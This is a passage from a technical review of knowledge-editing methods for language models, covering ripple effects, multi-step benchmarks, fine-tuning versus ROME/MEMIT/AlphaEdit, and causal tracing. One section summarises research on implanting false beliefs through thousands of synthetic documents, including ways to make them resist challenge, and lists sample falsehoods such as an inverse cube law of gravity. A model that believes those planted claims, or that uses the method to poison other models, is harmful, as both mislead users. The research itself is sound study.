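| Top-1 overlap, CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | – | – | 61–77 | 3 | 98 (WISE only) |

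## Which approach makes a model use a new fact, and not only repeat it?

If an edit changes a footballer's citizenship from France to Japan, the model should also change its answer when asked for the head of state of his country. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and the three standard scores don't measure them.

To answer the question about the head of state, the model has to combine the edit (footballer, citizenship, Japan) with a fact it already knows (Japan, head of state, the emperor). The loss for the edit covers only the first. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out that many different settings of the weights fit the edit perfectly but give different answers to every longer question. Which setting a method reaches depends on things like the layer it changes, its learning rate and the model's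 earlier training. Neither fine-tuning nor specialized editors can therefore guarantee ripple effects by fitting the edit well.

### Questions that take more than one step

Two benchmarks from 2023 test for ripple effects. RippleEdits checks the consequences of an edit, and MQuAKE uses questions that each combine two to four facts. Editing methods generally did badly on both in early results, according to a summary by Ye and colleagues.

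They suspect that the form of the tests is partly to blame. A common test asks the model to complete a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is" and scores the next few tokens with teacher forcing. The model has no room to work out who the father is first. Newer chat models usually answer such questions in steps, so Ye and colleagues sent the questions as ordinary chat messages and let the edited models write freely. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then rated from 0 to 5 how well each answer agreed with the new fact. The average ratings, rescaled to 100, were:

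| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT clearly beat fine-tuning here, though they would have tied on the usual tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning reached 100% on the edit prompts and 98.7% on reworded ones, about the same as ROME. But the fine-tuned model also preferred the new object on 92% of prompts about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 16% after ROME edits and 10% before editing. A model that tends to answer "Japan" to questions about citizenship will make mistakes in longer questions too. The comparison includes only one version of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether also training on facts to preserve, as Gangadhar and Stratos did, would close the gap.

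After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B's answers mostly succeeded or failed outright. About 57% got the top rating and 24% got zero. Among the correct answers, 81% worked through the steps in order, compared with 75% for the unedited model. The edit seems to supply one fact, which the model then uses with its existing ability to reason. MEMIT's ratings were also higher for more capable models, but this pattern is based on only four models.

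Specialized editors can overfit to an edit. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the new object on 73% of prompts about the same subject but a different relation, which is like answering "Japan" when asked for the footballer's employer. Part of this comes from the learning rate of 0.5 that most locate-then-edit methods have inherited from ROME and MEMIT. They use it to search for the value to write, then cut the resulting vector back to a permitted length. Ye and colleagues found that this produces vectors of very unusual length. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduced overfitting more than using MEMIT-LTI, a variant of MEMIT with three constraints added for that purpose. Badly chosen settings have therefore held back specialized editors as well as fine-tuning.

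### Models that take the new fact back

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, report much lower scores on questions from MQuAKE. They also measured how often a model states the new fact and then contradicts it. For example, after an edit with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then changed its answer to Paris. To provoke such reversals, they asked some questions directly, and in others they gave the model both the old and the new answer and instructed it to describe the subject first.

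| | Llama 3.1 8B: two-step questions right (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: contradicts the edit (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: two-step questions right (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: contradicts the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 19.8 | 47.3 | 9.0 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| EMMET | 18.5 | 22.9 | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| WISE | 35.0 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 74.5 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 6.5 | 75.3 | 5.8 |

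AdaLoRA, the ordinary fine-tuning method in this comparison, beat all three locate-then-edit methods on Llama 3.1 8B but lost to all three on Qwen2.5-7B. Scores also vary between studies. After editing with MEMIT, the same Llama model answered 10% of the questions correctly in one study and received a rating of 52 from Ye and colleagues in another. The two studies used different edits and questions, and a rating gives credit for partly correct answers, but that may not explain the whole difference.

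CODE, Li and colleagues' own method, is a form of fine-tuning with LoRA. It starts from an invented explanation of why the fact changed, for instance that France dismantled the tower and moved it to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. With this story in its prompt, the unedited model writes several lines of reasoning that lead to the new answer. CODE picks the one that makes the new answer most probable and trains the model to produce it without the story. In a second stage, the model being edited writes its own answers, and training minimizes

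sum over tokens of KL(predictions of the unedited model with the story ‖ predictions of the edited model without it)

The edited model thus learns to answer as the original would if it had just read the explanation.

Removing the story lowered accuracy on two-step questions from 67.0% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 75.3% to 62.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the second stage, which trains the model on its own answers, lowered accuracy to 5.0% on Llama and 11.0% on Qwen. This stage therefore seems at least as important as the story.

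CaKE, an earlier method that trains on additional multi-step examples, got 69.3% and 87.8% of the two-step questions right. With similar extra data, CODE scored 79.3% and 77.3%. But CaKE's edits did more damage. After 90 edits, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 72.0 to 39.4 with CaKE and to 71.7 with CODE. CODE is slow, taking over nine minutes for a single edit on one consumer graphics card, or 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90.

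Li and colleagues go further and argue that overwriting isolated facts is flawed, however well a method does it. To support this, they made unedited Qwen2.5-7B begin its answer with the new fact. The model then contradicted that fact in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when the prompt included the story. This is weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model was never trained on the new fact. The fact conflicts with what the model learned, so correcting it is the right response. The edited models contradicted themselves much less often.

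### Facts that come as a passage

New information often arrives as text instead of triples. A news report about a merger, for example, may contain a dozen connected facts. *AnyEdit* and similar work therefore define an edit as a question and a long answer whose content the model should reproduce. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning did this poorly. On Llama 3 8B, two sets of published results put FT-L's word-overlap score with the target passage at 7 and 11, below the unedited model's 24.

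*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* traces such failures to four choices that earlier baselines often got wrong:

- whether the loss covers one predicted token or every token of the answer
- whether to train one middle layer or all layers
- whether to train the MLP or the attention matrices
- whether to format the question with the chat template that the model saw in its instruction training

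Because its loss is faulty, FT-L trains on almost none of the tokens in a 100-token passage. AdaLoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains on all of them, scored 92 in earlier published results, so fine-tuning itself did not cause FT-L's failure.

The researchers tried combinations of these choices and kept the best versions of direct fine-tuning (FT-UKE) and AdaLoRA (AdaLoRA-UKE). They also found that earlier studies had hardly tested locality. Those studies checked a few MMLU questions after each edit, and even the worst method changed the score by no more than 1.2%. For a stricter test, the researchers compared the model's answers before and after each edit on three added questions: one about a related Wikipedia passage that shares no facts with the edit, one about a random passage, and one about an unrelated triple.

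The results below are for Llama 3 8B and use ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. UnKE and AnyEdit are specialized editors for free text. The two datasets, UnKEBench-Loc and AKEW-Loc, have about 1,000 edits each. The edit scores here are harmonic means, whereas the paper uses plain averages.

| | UnKEBench-Loc: efficacy | UnKEBench-Loc: generalization | UnKEBench-Loc: locality | UnKEBench-Loc: edit score | AKEW-Loc: efficacy | AKEW-Loc: generalization | AKEW-Loc: locality | AKEW-Loc: edit score |
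|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23.7 | 23.5 | 100.0 | 31.7 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 100.0 | 11.8 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.8 | 25.9 | 63.1 | 32.7 | 24.6 | 14.2 | 59.3 | 23.4 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 98.0 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| AdaLoRA-UKE | 93.9 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 70.9 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 36.6 | 59.3 |
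| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

FT-UKE answers reworded questions much better than AnyEdit. On UnKEBench-Loc, however, it changes other answers more, and AnyEdit scores slightly higher by harmonic mean. FT-UKE scores higher by the paper's plain average, 82.4 to 79.1, but that average also ranks the unedited model above ROME and AlphaEdit. On AKEW-Loc, FT-UKE is clearly ahead by both measures. Its average lead over the best specialized editor also grew from 6.8% to 10.8% as the number of edits in a batch increased.

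Two correct passages can use different words, so a locality of 50 doesn't mean that half the other answers became wrong. Measured by similarity in meaning, locality on UnKEBench-Loc is 81 for FT-UKE and 86 for AnyEdit. The low scores of ROME and AlphaEdit are not very surprising, because both methods write a single object for a single subject.

These benchmarks still reward a model for giving the passage back. They don't ask it to solve a problem for which the passage matters.

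### Training on thousands of invented documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use an implanted fact in other tasks and keep to it when challenged. The paper calls this belief depth, meaning how closely the fact behaves like one from the model's original training.

They implanted 24 false or doubtful claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fall into four classes:

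| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data end | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events within the period of the training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

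For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it is true, with background, evidence and consequences, because a claim alone leaves too much unspecified. For instance, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether a year on Earth would have a different length. They then used three methods to get this description into the model.

For *prompting*, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) to convince the model of the claim, then used the most effective one. For *AlphaEdit*, they split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject with an old and a new object, for example to change the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F.

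The third method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, has a language model write 40,000 documents that fit the description. The model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each type, then writes the documents and revises them once. Training uses LoRA and the usual next-token loss on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Each synthetic document starts with a fixed tag that is excluded from the loss. The tag and the web texts are meant to keep the trained model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

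### Using the fact, and keeping it under pressure

Three of the tests check for the claim indirectly. For the cake claim, the model has to write software for a smart oven (a *downstream task*), answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries (a *causal implication* question), and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run (a *Fermi estimate*, or rough calculation). Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

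Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, except with egregious claims. AlphaEdit did badly, often getting one detail or consequence of the story into the model but not a consistent whole. Success with claims about events after the model's training data is less impressive than it looks, because those claims mostly deny that some surprising event took place, and the unedited model's answers already agreed with many of them.

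The prompted models often gave up the claim when the researchers challenged it, and AlphaEdit did poorly again. The document-trained models usually kept to the claim and defended it with details from the invented story. The researchers used three kinds of challenge. In one, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

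Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced its agreement with the claims. The model switched between agreeing and disagreeing with a claim during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The document-trained model could be only pretending to believe the new fact. As a test, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they asked it to examine its own reasoning. The document-trained model behaved differently, which is some evidence against pretence but doesn't rule out a more persistent kind of role-play.

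They also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on general topics, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe mostly classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false. But the prompted models still gave up the claims in a debate, so this probe result isn't strong evidence that a fact is firmly implanted.

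A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted by document training. This time the probe learned from the implanted facts themselves and had to recognize false ones on a topic it hadn't seen. It caught most of them, but missed all the claims about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The probe may also have relied on something other than truth. The invented documents use words of surprise more often than web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe picked up on this.

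### Where document training fails

Document training is least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the false formula to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted much of the difference in success between claims, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Training on more varied text helped with the hardest claims. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. The model agreed with it in 80% of answers after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents.

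Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little effect on more plausible ones. The difficulty of implanting implausible claims matters less for someone updating a model with real changes in the world, because such changes are seldom as implausible as a new law of gravity.

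### How much of the gap comes from the data?

These results are not a fair comparison of fine-tuning and AlphaEdit, because document training uses tens of thousands of times as much text. The documents average about 500 tokens, which comes to about 20 million tokens for each claim. AlphaEdit works from sentences drawn from a description of the claim, and one such description, about patterns in financial trading, is only about 300 words long.

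Slocum and colleagues tried giving AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each sentence, but this brought no consistent improvement. This makes it less likely that AlphaEdit failed only for lack of data. However, the rewrites repeated the same claims, while the documents also showed the implications of those claims.

AlphaEdit is also a poor fit for connected stories. A sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. If the sentence names the state, year and topic first, the vector at the subject's last token also encodes those details, and the edit ties the new object to the whole phrase instead of the subject. The researchers looked for a balance between too little context and too much, but didn't find a good one.

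The AlphaEdit setup may also have been unusual. The paper describes changing the up-projection matrix of one MLP layer, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the down-projection in several layers. If that description is accurate, the result may understate what AlphaEdit can do. The comparison included no other specialized editor.

In the most informative comparison, which did not include AlphaEdit, the researchers kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions had produced them. With the fewest instructions, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tests of whether they could use the claim elsewhere. The training method and the number of texts were the same, so the variety of the documents must account for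 much of the difference.

Most of the recipes in earlier comparisons fine-tune on a single sentence and its rewordings, which may therefore produce models that repeat facts well but use them badly. This fits Ye and colleagues' results, in which fine-tuned models answered reworded prompts almost perfectly but failed most multi-step questions. But none of these studies used the belief-depth tests to compare fine-tuning with a specialized editor on the same small set of sentences, so we don't know which would do better with equal data.

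The change to the weights can be simple. LoRA with rank 1, the lowest possible, worked poorly after one pass over the documents but implanted the claims strongly after ten. ROME also makes a rank-1 change, though to only one matrix. The important factor seems to be how fully the training text covers the fact's consequences.

Generating such text with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per claim, and they estimate it would cost $16 with the cheaper GPT-4.1 Nano. At those prices, 3,000 facts would cost $240,000 or $48,000, before training. Plausible claims need less text, because models usually begin to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The method still makes more sense for a few important facts than for routine updates.

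It also has a side effect that the usual locality scores wouldn't detect. One claim was that a committee advising the US drug regulator had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on that claim brought up Relyvrio and its invented trial results when asked how the regulator generally evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. Adding web text and the tag made such mentions much rarer, but the final models still mentioned their implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model.

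## Does knowing where a fact is stored help in changing it?

ROME and MEMIT edit layers that Meng and colleagues chose with the help of causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a run on a corrupted prompt. Fine-tuning can match these editors without any such analysis, so it isn't obvious what the analysis contributes. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The *storage claim* is that a model keeps a fact in identifiable places, such as the MLPs of its middle layers.
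- The *placement claim* is that those places are the best ones to edit.
- The *update-rule claim* is that a theory of how those places store facts leads to a better way of calculating the change.

Each claim could be true without the others. A model might store a fact in layer 17 and still be easier to correct at layer 6, and ROME's formula might work well at both layers.

### Tracing effects and edit success

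Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the placement claim in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, since there is nothing to locate if the model doesn't know the fact. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the range of layers that MEMIT edits, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers and compared two numbers for each fact and layer:

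rewrite score = (p(new object) after − p(new object) before) / (1 − p(new object) before)

tracing effect = (p(old object) restored − p(old object) with noise) / (p(old object) clean − p(old object) with noise)

The rewrite score is 1 if the edit raises the new object's probability to 1. The tracing effect is 1 if restoring the activations returns the old object's probability to its value before noise was added. For one prompt about the Space Needle, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise cut this to 0.001. If restoring the activations raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

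At layer 6, the success of an edit had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the strength of the fact's tracing effect there. If the placement claim held for individual facts, this correlation should be positive. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

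The 94.7% probably overstates how much the layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variation likely comes from that one layer. Nearly all edits at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain.

Reworded prompts make a better test. On these, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's scores, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. With constrained fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained only 6.1%, and tracing added 0.2 points. Tracing was still a poor guide, but the layer also explained little of the variance, most of which presumably came from differences between facts.

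Tracing might fail to predict editing success because facts are spread across every layer. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, the edited layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding tracing effects raised the figure to 92.9%. They also found no useful link between a fact's location and editing success on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, or when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

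### Four other kinds of edit

An ordinary edit installs a new answer, whereas tracing measures what restores the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tested ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning on four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. The table shows the variance in rewrite score, in percentage points, that the tracing effect explained beyond the choice of layer. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

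| Editing problem | Goal | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
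| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the subject | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tracing added at most 1.1 percentage points of explained variance for erasing or strengthening a fact, where you would expect the fact's location to matter most. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from Fact Forcing, which has no practical use. Hase and colleagues attribute this gain to the noisy input that Fact Forcing shares with tracing. Even for Fact Forcing, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance.

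### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Their explanation is that all the layers add to one running sum, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 points to Ankara's score for a prompt about Gazi University and the other layers add nothing. If an edit makes layer 6 add 8 points to Glasgow's score, Glasgow scores 5 points higher than Ankara. The edit at layer 6 would work even if tracing had correctly identified layer 17.

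The example is too simple, because later layers also react to what earlier ones have added. Hase and colleagues find it surprising that an edit can work at so many layers, since reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it. They offer only a hypothesis to explain this. In their view, tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, which is a separate question from where best to intervene. Their results therefore count against the placement claim but don't settle the storage claim.

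Tracing may also be too unstable to locate a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with a second wording and to layer 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, the result moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but if they are typical, noise in the tracing partly explains why its results don't correlate with edit success, though tracing would still be no more useful for choosing a layer.

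Hase and colleagues caution that they studied short English prompts, two fairly small models and edits to MLP layers. Other kinds of knowledge, larger models or other ways of locating facts might give different results. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and, in each, edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the layer with the strongest effect moved from 8 to 14 after instruction tuning, so a layer chosen for the original model may not suit its chat version.

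### How much does the choice of layer matter?

Knowing where a fact is stored hardly matters for getting the model to learn an edit. Before choosing where LocFT-BF trains, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 zsRE edits in 160 separate runs, each training a different part of the model. In each of the 32 layers, they trained the whole layer, the attention component, the whole MLP, the up-projection alone or the down-projection alone. Efficacy was nearly perfect almost everywhere, including in attention, with occasional drops when they trained one of the larger components. The down-projection, which ROME and MEMIT also change, gave the most stable results.

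Generalization and capability depended much more on location. Generalization was highest in the early layers, roughly 3 to 8, fell in the middle, and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Capability also peaked early and late, but the late peak was higher. Training a whole layer or MLP helped the model apply the new facts to reworded questions, while training a single projection matrix did less damage to its general abilities. The other two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same broad pattern.

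The early peak in generalization includes layers 4 to 8, the range that AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3 8B. Locate-then-edit methods may therefore edit layers that are good for generalization, even though tracing can't identify the best layer for a particular fact. LocFT-BF edits layer 22 instead because Yang and colleagues prioritize capability and argue that more varied training data can make up for weaker generalization.

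Gangadhar and Stratos got a clear improvement from training fewer layers. With their full data recipe and 10,000 CounterFact edits, they trained only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, which are among the layers that MEMIT edits.

| GPT-J, 10,000 CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, with LoRA | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| Layers 3 to 5, without LoRA | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.2 | 91.1 |
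| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

The second version also drops LoRA and trains the weights directly, so the comparison changes two things at once. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, dropping LoRA while still training all the layers raised the edit score from 85.4 to 86.9. Generalization rose by almost five points, but locality rose only from 74.3 to 74.4. If GPT-J behaves similarly, dropping LoRA could explain its three-point gain in generalization, while most of its eight-point gain in locality would come from training fewer layers.

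It still isn't clear that these layers are special, because Gangadhar and Stratos didn't try the same method on, say, layers 15 to 17. Training any small part of the model might protect neighbouring facts. They also don't report fluency for this version, and the version that trained all the layers produced badly damaged text.

Most facts seem to share the same best layer for editing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports this for a majority of its samples and proposes finding the layer from gradients instead of repeated trial edits. This fits the results of Hase and colleagues, who found that the choice of layer mattered but that knowing each fact's traced location added almost nothing. One search per model may therefore be enough, instead of one per fact. At LocFT-BF's speed of 0.27 seconds per edit, a search that trains in all 160 places would take about 12 hours, plus the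 time for the capability tests.

A full search takes too much compute for the largest models, so Yang and colleagues reused the location they had found in Qwen2.5-7B. In the 72-billion-weight version, layer 19 is at the same relative depth as layer 6 in the smaller model. Using layer 19 instead of layer 6 raised generalization only from 65% to 68%, and efficacy was about 99% with either layer. A rough choice of layer was therefore good enough here, though a search might have found a better one.

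Tracing has a mixed record in recent studies of other kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that write by filling in hidden tokens instead of working from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing also worked well in many layers with weak tracing effects. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so Dream's low correlation is unlikely to be a fault of tracing alone. In the end, the researchers chose the layers by testing edits directly.

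*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) gives more support to tracing. In models that take speech as input, edits worked better at the layers and words with stronger tracing effects. Both this study and the diffusion study compare locations by their average results across facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing can help find a good region to edit even if it can't predict which facts will be easy to edit there.

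The improvement may also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers for a meta-learned editor on Gemma3, a model that handles images and text. Using traced layers instead of the last three raised efficacy from 94.8 to 95.2 and ordinary generalization from 93.1 to 93.3. The score rose from 70.9 to 75.0 on a harder test of generalization but fell from 19.8 to 17.4 on a harder test of locality.

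### What a successful edit says about storage

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for the idea that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. Wang and Veitch (2025) dispute this kind of inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Their example concerns truthfulness instead of single facts, and builds on earlier work that made the 32-layer model Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully by changing a few of its 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention component.

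The earlier method trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a fixed vector to their outputs. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, intervening on the chosen heads worked much better than intervening on 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. This seems to be good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

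But the added vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so they may simply have been worse vectors for the random heads. To compare the places fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each. They trained the edit by gradient descent on pairs of true and false answers, with a loss that favours the true one. In a simplified notation, the edit changes a layer's output r to

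r + (a · o) × (sum over chosen heads h of W_h b_h)

where o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that carries head h's output into the running sum. Training sets the vector a, which controls the strength of the edit for each input, and the vectors b_h, which determine what the edit adds at each chosen head.

With these trained edits, training the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but training 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that each matched the result of training all the heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

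An edit that writes through one head can still use information from the other 31, because a · o, as the formula is written, uses the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, and there may be many more ways to change a model's general behaviour than to replace one fact. The heads with accurate probes still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

Even for a single fact, an edit's success in one place is little evidence that the fact was stored there if the edit would work equally well in many others. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, ROME raised the new object's probability at nearly every layer, and fine-tuning reached nearly perfect efficacy almost everywhere in Llama 3 8B. ROME's success at a middle layer therefore does little by itself to show that the fact is stored there.

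Fine-tuning's success doesn't refute the storage claim either. Yang and colleagues take their results to mean that the capacity to acquire knowledge is widely distributed across the model. That is a reasonable conclusion about where a model can learn new facts, but it doesn't show where existing facts are stored.

### The evidence for choosing MLPs and the subject's last token

Tracing pointed to MLPs and the subject's last token, as well as to particular layers. Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average when it writes at that token than at others. They also cite editing experiments in which changing MLP weights worked better than changing attention weights. They consider both useful results of tracing, but note that comparing individual facts would give stronger evidence for the choice of token.

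Ordinary fine-tuning can make only limited use of knowing where a fact is stored. It changes weights that act on every token, so it can't confine the edit to the subject's last token. It can confine the edit to MLPs, and Yang and colleagues found that down-projection matrices were a stable choice. But training attention also gave high efficacy, so edits can work outside MLPs too.

### Fine-tuning where the model looks a fact up

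*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that localization helps if it finds the right part of the mechanism. Earlier work suggests that a model recalls a fact in two stages. In the *fact lookup* stage, MLPs add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the vector at the subject's name. In the *extraction* stage, later components pick out the relevant piece and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, so it may favour extraction over lookup. Editing the extraction stage could change the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the old fact available to other prompts.

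Guo and colleagues edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. They had two ways of finding the lookup MLPs:

- For facts about athletes, they trained probes to read the sport from the vectors at each layer. They chose the layers where the accuracy of the probes rose quickly, since that is where the model seems to add the sport.
- For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they first identified the components that affect the answer directly and treated these as the extraction stage. They then chose the MLPs with the largest effect on the answer through those components.

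They then fine-tuned only the chosen MLPs on 16 or 64 facts at a time. The loss had one part for the new answers, one for other facts from the dataset that should stay the same, and one for ordinary text. For comparison, they used the same loss to fine-tune components picked by causal tracing, randomly picked components with the same total number of weights, all the MLPs, and the whole model.

The differences were largest on tests that changed the format of the question. In one task, the researchers assigned randomly chosen athletes a different sport, then tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning the lookup MLPs made the model choose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives did, and edits made with those alternatives hardly carried over to this format. On CounterFact, fine-tuning the lookup MLPs did best on multiple-choice and reworded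 questions and caused slightly less damage to neighbouring facts. Training the parts selected by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

In another test, the edited models were trained on the true sports of half of the athletes, then checked to see whether the true sports of the other half came back. The models recovered as much as 63% of the old information after edits to traced components, but about 20% after edits to lookup MLPs. After the edits to traced components, probes could still read the old sport from the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy, even though the models now gave the new answer. This is what the override explanation predicts for edits that leave the original fact in place.

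Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence for the placement claim, because they apply the same training method in different places and, in most cases, train the same number of weights. Their comparison is also less open to Wang and Veitch's objection, since random places did worse. But when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most of the places did about equally well. The relearning test was informative for only one task, because on the others the old facts came back too easily or not at all.

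The study also didn't include ROME, MEMIT or any other specialized editor, so it supports choosing the right components for fine-tuning but doesn't show that fine-tuning them works better than those methods. Its 64 facts are far fewer than the thousands in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Finding the lookup MLPs takes manual analysis, which would be hard to justify if a short search over layers gave similar results.

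Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gangadhar and Stratos used multiple-choice or relearning tests, so edits to the layers they chose may leave more of the old fact behind than their scores suggest. The location of an edit could also help explain why ROME and MEMIT did better than fine-tuning on multi-step questions in the study by Ye and colleagues. Both editors change MLPs at the subject's name, where the model is thought to look up facts, so later steps of its reasoning may be more likely to use the new fact. This explanation is speculative, because Ye and colleagues didn't test where each method's edits took effect.

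### When later training damages an edit

Edited models often get further training, for example to prepare them for a particular job. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, tested whether edits survive such training. They edited several models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit and then trained them on 170,000 commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

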